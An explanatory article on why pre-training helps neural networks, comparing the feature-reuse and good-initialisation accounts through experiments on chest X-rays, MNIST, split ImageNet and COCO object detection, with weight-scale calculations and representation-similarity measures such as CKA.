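# Why pre-training helps neural networks: reused features or a good starting point

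## What is carried over when a pre-trained network is fine-tuned

Pre-training means training a neural network on one task, the source, before training it on another, the target. Fine-tuning is the second round of training, which starts from the weights that the first round produced. Pre-training is standard when labelled examples are scarce or expensive, as in medical imaging, and it often gives a more accurate network, a shorter training run, or both. People usually explain this benefit by saying that the network keeps using what it learned on the source, but since 2019 several groups have found that part of the benefit remains when they scramble the learned patterns and keep only the overall scale of the weights.

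### From photographs to chest X-rays

An image classifier passes an image through a stack of layers, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight and adds up the products. Usually a rectifier (ReLU) then changes any negative sum to zero before the unit passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. In a convolutional network, a unit's weights form a small grid called a filter, and the network applies the same filter at every position in the image.

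A feature is a pattern in the input to which a unit, or a group of units, responds. The patterns are simple in the lowest layers. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the first-layer filters of its photograph classifier as mostly edge or texture detectors. Units in higher layers combine these responses to detect more complex patterns.

This section's example is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 24 million weights. Its source task is classifying photographs from ImageNet, whose standard version holds roughly a million labelled images in 1,000 classes. Its target task uses CheXpert, a set of 223,000 chest X-rays. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks on these X-rays to recognise five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Because the original output layer predicts the 1,000 photograph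 classes, they replaced it with a new one that has five outputs. The remaining layers started training on the X-rays from their ImageNet weights.

ImageNet photographs and chest X-rays have little in common. A photograph usually has one clear subject, whereas Raghu and colleagues point out that the sign of pneumonia in an X-ray may be a local white patch. Edge detectors might be useful for both tasks, but it is much less clear why units that respond to dogs or cars would help with reading X-rays.

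### The two explanations

In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022) define the feature reuse hypothesis as the claim that weights learned on the source yield features that are useful on the target, and that these weights do not change substantially during fine-tuning. Either part can be true without the other. An edge detector might remain after fine-tuning but contribute almost nothing to the diagnosis, while a texture detector might help early in training and then turn into something quite different.

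Most researchers have taken for granted some version of the hypothesis that pre-training helps because the network reuses features it has already learned. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, note that pre-training often helps even when the target images look nothing like the source images, which counts against this hypothesis.

According to the initialisation account, pre-trained weights help because they are a good starting point for training, whether or not the network keeps using any particular pattern. In the narrowest version, they help only because the weights in each layer have a suitable average size. Broader versions concern the loss landscape, which is how the loss varies as the weights change. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, found that the loss changes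 less abruptly with transferred weights, which makes training faster and more stable. Neyshabur and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from the same weights end up in the same low-loss region, or basin. The broader versions are harder to tell apart from feature reuse, since the landscape may be smooth because the network already has good edge detectors.

Stated loosely, the two explanations are compatible, because reused features are themselves a property of the starting weights. Fine-tuning on CheXpert uses no ImageNet photographs or labels, so pre-training on ImageNet can contribute only through those weights, apart from the architecture, which a network trained from scratch can share. An experiment can settle which property of the weights matters. It may be the exact arrangement of values that makes a filter an edge detector, or something coarser, such as the mean and variance of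 the weights in a layer, which could be the same in a network with no edge detectors.

### Why the scale of the weights matters

The average size of the weights could account for some of the benefit of pre-training because a signal passes through many layers, and each one multiplies it by its weights. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated this effect for networks with rectifiers.

Take one unit with n inputs. Before the rectifier, its output is

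y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that the weights are independent random draws with mean zero, and that they are independent of the inputs. Each product then has a variance equal to the weight variance times the mean squared input, and the variances of the n products add up:

Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E[x²]

The inputs are the outputs of the layer below after its rectifier. If those outputs were spread symmetrically around zero, the rectifier has wiped out half of them, and with them half of the mean square. So E[x²] is half the variance of the layer below, and

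Var(y) = ½ · n · Var(w) · Var(y of the layer below)

Each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by ½ · n · Var(w), and these factors compound over many layers. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore draw the weights with variance 2/n, which makes the factor exactly 1. This rule, called Kaiming initialisation, is a common form of random initialisation for networks with rectifiers.

For a layer with 3 × 3 filters over 64 input channels, n is 576 and the rule gives a standard deviation of √(2/576), or about 0.059. If ten such layers are stacked and their weights are drawn with half that standard deviation, the weight variance is a quarter of what it should be, so each layer reduces the variance of the signal to a quarter. After ten layers the variance has fallen by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, and a typical output is about a thousandth of its proper size. With twice the right standard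 deviation, a typical output is about a thousand times too large. An error of a factor of two would hardly matter in one layer, but repeated over ten layers it can stop training.

The same reasoning applies to the gradients, the signals that travel backwards through the network and determine how each weight should change. He and colleagues consider a published network with ten convolutional layers. If every weight starts with a standard deviation of 0.01, the gradient that reaches the second layer is about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule, and the lower layers hardly learn. The network's designers had trouble training their deeper models, and they got around the bad starting point by pre-training a shallower network on the same task and using its weights to start the deeper ones.

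The calculation applies only partly to ResNet-50, because that network uses batch normalisation. This rescales the signals inside the network to a standard mean and variance during training, so the forward signal cannot fade in the way just described. Scale still has a milder effect, because an update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. How much of the benefit of pre-training comes from scale in a modern network therefore has to be determined by experiment.

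### Comparing three starting points

The experiment that recurs in this literature trains the same architecture on the same target data from three different starting points.

| Starting point | What it keeps from the source network | Names in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | None of the weights | RI, training from scratch |
| Statistics-matched initialisation | The mean and variance of the weights in each layer or tensor | Mean Var, ST, Per_Param_Mean_SD |
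| Weight transfer | The exact weights | WT, standard transfer |

To build the statistics-matched network, the experimenter computes the mean and variance of the pre-trained weights in a layer and draws new weights independently from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. A filter that used to detect edges becomes noise of about the same strength. Raghu and colleagues introduced this control as "Mean Var" and found that it sped up training.

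Suppose an X-ray classifier reaches an AUC of 80% from random initialisation, 82% from matched statistics and 90% from weight transfer. (The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is chance.) The 2-point gap between random and matched initialisation measures the value of the pre-trained scale. The 8-point gap between matched initialisation and weight transfer measures the value of whatever redrawing the weights destroyed, most plausibly the features. Matsoukas and colleagues divide this second gap by the weight-transfer score to get their index of feature reuse.

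The gap of 8 points may overstate the part played by features, because redrawing a layer does more than destroy its features. It also evens out differences in strength between filters, removes any unusually large weights, and breaks every correlation between weights. In addition, matching the variance of the weights doesn't guarantee that the variance of the signals will match, because the formula above assumes independent weights and learned weights are not independent.

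The estimate for scale depends on the baseline. The inherited statistics can look valuable because the random baseline is badly scaled, or because the learning rate (the size of each training step) suits one starting point better than another. Matsoukas and colleagues guarded against the learning-rate problem by searching for a suitable rate separately for each initialisation, and settled on a rate three times higher for random initialisation than for the other two. They did not, however, test a network that keeps its learned patterns but has them at the wrong scale. If features help only when the scale is right, the benefit comes from having both, and dividing it into 2 points and 8 points is partly a matter of convention.

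The choice of measure also matters. Convergence speed is the number of training steps a network needs to reach a given performance, while final performance is the level it reaches by the end of training. Raghu and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach an AUC of 91% on an eye-disease task. Neyshabur and colleagues averaged the training accuracy over 100 passes through the data, which gives a higher score to a network that improves early.

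A better starting point can speed up training without improving the final result. He and colleagues compared their rule, Kaiming initialisation, with the older Xavier initialisation, which in their comparison sets the variance to 1/n and ignores the rectifier. Both rules worked in a 22-layer network, but the error began to fall earlier with Kaiming initialisation. In a 14-layer network, the final error rates were nearly the same, at 33.8% and 33.9%. The choice of rule determined whether the network learned at all only at 30 layers, where training with Xavier initialisation stalled completely. So even if matched statistics reproduce the faster training that comes with pre-training, they may not reproduce a gain in final accuracy.

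### Comparing layers with CCA and CKA

The three-way comparison treats the network as a black box. To find out whether features persist, researchers also compare the activations of two networks, or of one network before and after fine-tuning. They run both on the same images and record the output of every unit for each image. Matching the units one by one doesn't work, because unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another.

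Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this by comparing combinations of units. It finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer so that the two sums are as strongly correlated as possible across the images. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of the correlations is a common summary score. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) presents it as an advantage that the score does not change under any invertible linear mixing of the units, since networks routinely apply such mixing between layers.

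That tolerance has a price. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure of this kind can no longer tell layers apart once they have at least as many units as there are images and their activations span the full range of possibilities. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relations between images. For each network, one draws up a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of images. If two X-rays get similar activations in one network and also in the other, and the same holds across the other pairs, the score is high. In its usual linear form,

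CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the activations of the two layers, with one row per image and one column per unit, each column shifted to have mean zero. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network from different random starts, then tried to match each layer to its counterpart in the other copies by picking the layer with the highest score. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the versions of CCA they tried did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. This is good evidence that CKA captures something real about what a layer does, and it has since become one of the most common measures in the field.

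A high CKA score is nonetheless weak evidence that a feature is useful. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) added enough random noise to two ResNets to swamp their weights, then compared their first layers. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pre-trained ResNet and its fine-tuned version. This happens because images that are similar pixel by pixel tend to produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, even a random one. When Cui and colleagues subtracted the similarity due to the images themselves, the scores were 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair. Their illustration used only 20 images, but Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found the same problem with a different experiment in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They compared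 a network trained on correct labels with one trained to memorise random labels and one that was untrained. CKA between the early layers of the first network and those of the other two was fairly high, even though the filters looked entirely different and were not equally useful for classification.

A low score can also mislead. Davari and colleagues shifted a trained network's activations for some images in a direction that did not affect how well a simple classifier could separate the classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to nearly zero, but a single classifier still sorted both sets with more than 90% accuracy. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested CCA and CKA against differences in how networks behave and found that both often tracked these differences poorly.

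Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of a large network change little in training even when they start from random weights, which contain no learned features. A first layer that looks the same before and after fine-tuning is therefore evidence of feature reuse only to the extent that it changed less than a randomly initialised one would have. Showing that features are useful requires removing them and measuring how much performance drops. Matsoukas and colleagues do this by keeping the pre-trained weights up to a certain depth, starting all the layers above from random weights with the same statistics as the pre-trained ones, and recording how performance on the target task changes as they move the boundary.

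## Early tests on handwritten digits and on a divided ImageNet, 2010 to 2014

Researchers were already redrawing pre-trained weights at random, and transferring only the layers below a certain depth, before the work on medical images. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues redrew the weights of networks that read handwritten digits. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues copied layers between photograph classifiers.

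### Pre-training one layer at a time

The pre-training that Erhan and colleagues studied uses no labels. Until the mid-2000s, researchers had great trouble training deep networks in which every unit is connected to every unit in the layer below. In 2006, several groups got around this by training the layers one by one on unlabelled data, then fine-tuning the whole network with labels.

Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, describes pre-training with restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a layer of input units and a layer of hidden units, and training adjusts the weights between them until the machine generates images that resemble the training images. The activity of its hidden units then becomes the training data for a second machine, and so on for each further layer. The experimenter copies all the weights into an ordinary network, adds an output layer and fine-tunes the network.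 Erhan and colleagues also pre-trained layers as denoising auto-encoders, by blanking out some of the inputs at random and training each layer to restore them.

Their main dataset was MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. They pre-trained and fine-tuned on the same images, so the large benefit of pre-training on MNIST could not come from seeing more data. With up to 400 random seeds per setting, the test error of pre-trained networks fell steadily as the number of hidden layers rose from one to four. Without pre-training, the error rose after two layers, and networks with five could not learn the task properly.

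### Redrawing the weights from a histogram

The simplest explanation was that pre-training makes the weights larger, and that larger weights are a better starting point. The standard random initialisation of the time drew each weight uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit. For a unit connected to all 784 pixels of a digit, the range is about −0.036 to 0.036.

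Erhan and colleagues tested this by pre-training a network and making a histogram of the weights in each layer, and another of the biases (the constants that units add to their sums). They then drew new values independently from these histograms and fine-tuned from there. This closely resembles the statistics-matched initialisation that Raghu and colleagues used on medical images in 2019, but a histogram preserves the whole distribution, not only its mean and variance. The test errors on MNIST were as follows, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.1 points.

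| Network | Uniform random weights | Weights redrawn from histograms | Pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | 1.81% | 1.94% | 1.41% |
| 2 hidden layers | 1.77% | 1.69% | 1.37% |

With two hidden layers, pre-training lowered the error by 0.40 points. The redrawn weights lowered it by 0.08 points, which Erhan and colleagues did not find significant. With one hidden layer, the redrawn weights did slightly worse than ordinary random ones. Most of the benefit of pre-training therefore depended on how the weights were arranged, as the feature reuse hypothesis predicts.

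The result is limited, though, because the networks had only one or two hidden layers, which gives errors of scale little room to compound. Networks with four or five layers, where random initialisation worked badly, would have been a harder test. Erhan and colleagues also noticed that the pre-trained weights included an unusual number of extreme values, and suggested that drawing weights independently from such a distribution might itself do harm. The experiment therefore shows that the distribution of pre-trained weights can't fully explain the benefit of pre-training, but a better-chosen random distribution might still have closed part of the gap. The experiment also measured only final error, not convergence speed.

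### Optimisation or regularisation

Having set scale aside, Erhan and colleagues compared two hypotheses about the region of weight space in which pre-training leaves the network. According to the optimisation hypothesis, training from that region reaches a lower training loss. According to the regularisation hypothesis, pre-training confines the network to solutions that do better on new images, even if they fit the training images less well. (Regularisation is any restriction that discourages a network from fitting the accidents of its training set.)

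Erhan and colleagues described the regularisation idea using basins of attraction, which are regions from which training leads to the same minimum. In their scheme, random initialisation lands in basin k with probability rₖ, and pre-training lands there with probability πₖ. If training never leaves its starting basin, the only effect of pre-training is to replace rₖ with πₖ, and it helps when πₖ is high for basins whose minima give a low test error. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a real network, and they offered the scheme only as an illustration.

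The optimisation and regularisation hypotheses make different predictions about training error, so the researchers followed 400 networks with pre-training and 400 without, recording the loss on training and test images after every pass through the data. Networks with one hidden layer reached a lower training loss after pre-training, as the optimisation hypothesis predicts, but deeper ones did not necessarily do so. Whenever a pre-trained network and one without pre-training had the same training loss, the pre-trained one had the lower test loss, which favours the regularisation hypothesis.

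In an earlier experiment by members of the same group, which limited the top layer to 20 units, pre-trained networks had instead ended with a lower training error than networks without pre-training. But that experiment had stopped training early, which is itself a form of regularisation. When Erhan and colleagues repeated it without early stopping, the pre-trained networks had a higher training error but still a lower test error.

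Erhan and colleagues also varied the size of the hidden layers from 25 to 800 units. Pre-training helped the large networks and hurt the small ones. A regulariser could well have this effect, since a small network has little capacity to spare. They also suggested that pre-training may use up all of a small network's hidden units on patterns that account for much of the variation between images but do little to help tell a 4 from a 9. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a benefit that comes only from the size of the weights, because it makes the outcome depend on which patterns the units have learned.

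### A practically unlimited stream of digits

A regulariser should help less as the data grow, because a network cannot memorise a stream of images that never repeats. To test whether pre-training behaves this way, Erhan and colleagues used InfiniteMNIST, a program that produces new digits by randomly distorting the originals. They gave the pre-trained networks 2.5 million unsupervised updates followed by 7.5 million supervised ones, and gave the other networks 10 million supervised updates.

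The advantage of pre-training did not shrink. For two standard regularisers, which penalise large weights, the best strength on the same stream was zero, as expected. When Erhan and colleagues retested one-layer networks on the 10 million examples used for training, the pre-trained network made fewer errors there too. These results made pre-training look like an aid to optimisation, although it had looked like regularisation on a finite dataset.

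Their way out was to say that the starting point matters because training has trouble getting away from it. They used sigmoid units, whose output flattens out for large inputs. As the weights grow during training, the network becomes more nonlinear, and moving from one basin to another gets harder. The earliest examples should then have an outsized influence. To test this they took a stream of 10 million examples, replaced one million at a time with fresh ones, and measured how much the outputs of the finished network varied over ten such replacements. Replacing early examples did change the outputs more than replacing those in the middle, and pre-trained networks varied less throughout. (The last examples also had a strong effect, because the learning rate was constant.)

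The evidence from the stream is weaker than that from MNIST because the comparison used a single random seed. The theory behind it is also dated. *Representation Learning*, a later textbook chapter, says researchers no longer consider local minima a serious problem in training neural networks, but that pre-training may still lead to regions that training would not otherwise reach.

The two explanations are compatible, because a good starting point can consist of useful features. Pictures of the filters showed that the first layer of a pre-trained network contained detectors for pen strokes, which looked much the same after 7.5 million updates with labels. The third layer had changed more. Comparing the pictures only by eye, Erhan and colleagues concluded that pre-training produces features that capture the main ways in which the images vary, and that the network starts near a good solution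 because some of these features are close to what the classifier needs.

### Why layer-by-layer pre-training fell out of use

Within a year, other methods had removed part of the problem that this kind of pre-training solved. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, examined why deep networks trained so badly from standard random weights, and introduced the Xavier initialisation. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, replaced the S-shaped activation functions with rectifiers, which pass the gradient through active units undiminished.

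They trained networks with and without unsupervised pre-training on four image datasets. On NORB, a set of more than 200,000 labelled images of toys, pre-training cut the error of networks with the older tanh units from 19.29% to 17.66%. With rectifiers, the error was 16.40% without pre-training and 16.46% with it. On MNIST, pre-training still cut the error of rectifier networks from 1.43% to 1.20%. It also helped rectifier networks a great deal when only a small fraction of NORB was labelled, though the gap closed as that fraction grew. These results suggest that layer-by-layer pre-training had helped in two ways. It made up for units and starting weights that were hard to train, which better design could do with less computation, and it drew information from unlabelled images, which matters most when there are few labels.

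Speech recognition gave a similar result. In *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Tóth matched the accuracy of pre-trained deep networks without pre-training. In 2015, the Kaiming rule improved random initialisation for rectifiers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* records that other methods later matched the performance of pre-training with Boltzmann machines. Hinton compares the stacked machines to an enzyme because they helped researchers make the transition to deep learning and were not needed afterwards. The method disappeared from most vision work, though pre-training on labelled photographs continued.

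### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

Networks trained on natural images nearly always learn the same kind of first layer, but the last layer has to be specific to its task. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to know where between these layers the features stop being general.

In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two sets of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. To test the first four layers, for example, they copied those layers from network A into a new network, gave the upper four layers random weights, and trained the new network on B. They did this once with the copied layers frozen and once with all the layers free to change. They repeated the procedure for every number of copied layers from one to seven.

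Frozen layers from A may do badly on B because their features are too specialised for A, or because copying them separates layers that learned together. A layer may come to depend on details of the next layer that the next layer cannot relearn from random weights. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. To measure it, they copied the first n layers from network B, froze them, put random weights above them and trained on B again. They named this control a "selffer" network. Its frozen features suit the task perfectly, and the original network had a good set of upper layers to go with them, so any loss must come from separating the layers. If the selffer network falls 3 points short of the original and the network with layers from A falls 5 points short, co-adaptation accounts for 3 points and specialised features for the other 2.

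The original networks classified 62.5% of the B images correctly. Selffer networks matched this when they kept one or two layers. They lost accuracy when they kept three to six, most at four and five, but had almost recovered by six and seven. Layers from A transferred almost perfectly at depths one and two and progressively less well after that. Comparing the two sets of results, Yosinski and colleagues attributed most of the transfer loss at layers three to five to broken co-adaptation, and most of it at layers six and seven to specialised features. A drop in accuracy after transferring the middle layers is therefore poor evidence that their features are useless for the new task.

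Features also transferred less well when the tasks were less similar. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by about 8 points when Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet at random, and by about 25 points when they put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other.

### The gain that survived fine-tuning

Networks with frozen layers from A at best matched networks trained from scratch on B. Transfer improved results only when all the layers could change. Networks that started with layers from A and were then fine-tuned beat the original B networks by 1.6 percentage points on average, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. Even a single transferred layer helped. The gain remained after 450,000 further training steps on a large target set of 645,000 images, even though people usually justify pre-training by a shortage of data.

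Longer training does not explain the transferred networks' advantage. Selffer networks whose layers were all free to change trained for as many total steps as the transferred networks, but did no better than the originals. The transferred networks beat these selffer networks by 1.4 points on average.

This comparison also helps test whether the scale of the weights explains the gain, although Yosinski and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. A and B are random halves of the same dataset, so layers trained on either should have nearly the same weight statistics. If well-scaled initial weights were enough, the selffer networks should have gained as much as the transferred ones, but they did not. The transferred layers had also been trained on another 645,000 images, which most likely produced the gain. Yosinski and colleagues did not measure how far the copied layers moved during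 fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether the gain came from features that stayed in place or from a better starting point for training.

Yosinski and colleagues also tried frozen layers of random, untrained weights. Jarrett and colleagues had reported in 2009 that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones in small networks on a small dataset. In the eight-layer network, accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. Even features learned from the dissimilar half of ImageNet were therefore much better than random weights. But Yosinski and colleagues did not match the random weights to the statistics of the trained ones, and with three random layers the training loss did not converge. They accepted that other layer sizes or a different random initialisation might do much better, so the lack of learned features may not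 explain the whole drop in accuracy.

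## Object detection without pre-training, 2018

Yosinski and colleagues found that pre-training improved final accuracy even with 645,000 target images. Four years later, *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) found no such improvement in object detection. Most detectors at the time started from ImageNet weights, and many researchers thought that training a detector from random weights would need a special design. He, Girshick and Dollár trained standard detectors from scratch for longer than usual and matched the accuracy of the pre-trained versions.

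### Detection and average precision

An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and names its class. The usual benchmark, COCO, has about 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. It covers 80 classes and averages about seven labelled objects per image. He and colleagues mostly used Mask R-CNN, a detector whose main part, the backbone, is an image classifier such as ResNet-50 without its output layer. Further layers use the backbone's features to propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. ImageNet pre-training supplies weights only for the backbone.

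A predicted box rarely fits exactly, so the benchmark measures its overlap with the true box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the overlap is 0.67. A prediction counts as correct if it names the right class and its overlap reaches a chosen threshold.

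The detector also gives each box a confidence score. Evaluation goes through the boxes from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision, or AP, is precision averaged over all levels of recall, so false alarms and missed objects both lower it. The main COCO score averages AP over the classes and, as *RT-DETRv4* (2025) describes, over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box in the example would be correct at four of them. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the winners of the 2017 COCO competition reached 50.5.

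### Normalisation and longer training

Training from scratch required two changes. The first was to batch normalisation, which takes its mean and variance from the current batch of images. Detectors work on large images, here about 800 by 1,333 pixels, so only two fitted on each graphics processor. A mean and variance computed from two images are very noisy. A pre-trained network can avoid this by keeping the values from ImageNet fixed, but a randomly initialised network has no such values.

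He and colleagues tried two replacements for standard batch normalisation that work with small batches. Group normalisation computes the mean and variance within each image, and synchronised batch normalisation computes them across the images on all eight processors. They used the same layers in the pre-trained networks, and those became more accurate too. Part of the apparent need for pre-training therefore came from a difficulty with small batches rather than from features.

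"Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" also tested a detector with an older backbone, VGG-16, which has no normalisation layers. With Kaiming initialisation, the detector reached 35.2 AP from scratch, against 35.6 with pre-training. Well-scaled random weights were enough to train a network of that depth.

The second change was to train for longer. Researchers usually fine-tuned detectors for 90,000 or 180,000 steps, but He and colleagues trained for up to 540,000 in their main comparison and longer in a few others. They cut the learning rate tenfold for the last 60,000 steps and tenfold again for the last 20,000. They kept the other settings, although earlier researchers had chosen them for pre-trained networks.

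### How short schedules hid the result

The AP on the COCO validation images depended strongly on when training stopped.

| Training steps | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pre-trained | ResNet-101, from scratch | ResNet-101, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
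| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

With ResNet-50, the pre-trained network scores 3.5 points higher than the one trained from scratch after 180,000 steps, a normal length for fine-tuning. The gap shrinks to 0.3 points at 360,000 steps and is gone at 540,000. The pre-trained network had almost finished improving by 180,000 steps, while the other still had much further to improve, so comparing them only at that point would wrongly suggest that pre-training makes better detectors.

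With synchronised batch normalisation, ResNet-50 reached 39.3 AP from scratch and 39.0 with pre-training. A much larger backbone, ResNeXt-152, reached 50.9 from scratch and 50.3 with pre-training. The figures don't include the spread across repeated runs, so the small lead of the networks trained from scratch may be chance. It is more certain that these networks catch up, because this happened in several different detectors.

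Training from scratch had a clearer advantage when boxes had to fit closely. At an overlap threshold of 0.75, it was ahead by 1.0 point with ResNet-50 and 0.8 with ResNet-101. In the related task of locating points on the human body, such as joints, training from scratch caught up within the usual 180,000 steps, reaching 65.6 AP against 65.5 with pre-training. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that pre-training on ImageNet helps little with such tasks because its labels identify what is in an image but not where it is.

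### Fewer training images

They then repeated the comparison on smaller parts of COCO. With 35,000 images, even the pre-trained network overfitted under the original settings. They searched for better settings using the pre-trained network and applied the same ones to the network trained from scratch, which biases the comparison towards pre-training. They also chose the settings for the smaller subsets to suit pre-training.

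| COCO training images | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 images, training from scratch still matched pre-training, but it took 220,000 steps instead of 60,000. It fell behind somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. Tuning the settings separately for random initialisation raised its score at 1,000 images from 3.5 to 5.4, still far below the 9.9 reached with pre-training.

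At 1,000 images, the randomly initialised network eventually reached the same training loss as the pre-trained one but did much worse on new images, so slow training does not explain this failure. Pre-training therefore improved generalisation there, in line with the regularisation hypothesis of Erhan and colleagues. On the full dataset, it only made optimisation faster. Erhan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the advantage of pre-training persisted with an unlimited stream of digits, but their networks used sigmoid units and had no normalisation layers.

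The number of images in a dataset is only a rough measure of how much a network can learn from it. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark, He and colleagues reached 82.7 with pre-training and 77.6 from scratch, and longer training did not close the gap. VOC scoring accepts looser boxes than COCO scoring, so its scores are higher. They trained on 15,000 VOC images, more than in the 10,000-image COCO subset on which training from scratch had kept up with pre-training. But VOC has only 20 classes and 2.3 objects per image, or about 35,000 objects in all. The 10,000-image COCO subset has about 70,000 objects and the 3,500-image subset about 25,000, so by this count VOC falls between them. Matsoukas and colleagues later found that dataset size also matters in medical transfer.

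The breakdown point also varies between detectors. *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) summarises a follow-up study in which ImageNet pre-training helped with a fifth of COCO's labels, about 24,000 images, but reduced accuracy with all of them. The same study tried self-training, in which a trained detector labels extra images, here from ImageNet, and a new detector also learns from those labels. Self-training added 1.3 to 3.4 points at every dataset size. ImageNet's images therefore contained information useful for COCO, but detectors did not gain it from pre-training on the class labels.

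### What equal accuracy leaves open

Equal final accuracy does not show that the pre-trained detectors had stopped using their ImageNet features. They may have kept the same edge and texture features throughout, while the detectors trained from random weights learned equally good ones from COCO. This is plausible because COCO's roughly 900,000 labelled objects are not far short of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. He and colleagues explain that training from random weights takes longer because the network has to learn the edges and textures that pre-training would have provided.

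They also mention that people often freeze the first few layers of a detector during fine-tuning. Because frozen layers don't change, the detector keeps using their pre-trained features, even if a detector trained from scratch would eventually score as well. This experiment compared only the networks' scores. Measuring reuse would require looking inside the networks or removing the features.

The faster convergence could come from the pre-trained features, the scale of the weights, or both. He and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they didn't test random weights with the same statistics as the pre-trained ones. The results at 1,000 images fit feature reuse better than scale alone, because the randomly initialised network had no lasting difficulty fitting its training data. Even so, a different random starting point might have led to a solution that generalised better.

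The difference in training between the two detectors depends on whether one counts images or pixels. He and colleagues assumed 100 passes through ImageNet and 24 through COCO for the pre-trained detector, against 72 passes through COCO for the one trained from scratch. That is about 131 million images for the pre-trained detector and only 8.5 million for the other. But COCO images are much larger, so the totals in pixels are almost equal, at about 9.5 trillion and 9.1 trillion. Training from scratch required no ImageNet labels, but it took roughly as much computation. For someone who can download the pre-trained weights, the relevant comparison is 24 passes through COCO against 72.

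The result is compatible with the gain Yosinski and colleagues found with a large target set. Their source and target were both classification tasks drawn from ImageNet, so a network trained on one half could learn distinctions that were useful in the other. Detection also requires accurate object positions, which ImageNet labels do not give.

### Vision transformers and hidden patches

If the source task limits what pre-training can offer, a different source task might do better. Li, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, tested this with a newer kind of backbone. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and lets each patch draw information from the others in every layer. Li and colleagues put such backbones into Mask R-CNN and compared random initialisation with four kinds of pre-training:

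- Supervised pre-training used ImageNet images and their class labels.
- MoCo v3 used the images without labels, and trained the network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image.
- BEiT and MAE hid many of the patches and trained the network to predict what was missing.

They tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) separately for each initialisation. The randomly initialised networks did best with twice the weight decay that worked best for the pre-trained ones. They also trained the randomly initialised networks for up to 400 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 100 for the others. The best AP for each initialisation was as follows.

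| Initialisation | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Supervised | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| BEiT | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| MAE | 50.3 | 53.3 |

Training from scratch beat supervised pre-training by 1.0 point with the base model and 1.4 with the large one, but took about four times as long. Pre-training on hidden patches beat both, and its advantage over training from scratch grew from 1.4 points with the base model to 2.6 with the large one. He and colleagues had shown that supervised pre-training added nothing to final accuracy on COCO, but this did not hold for pre-training in general.

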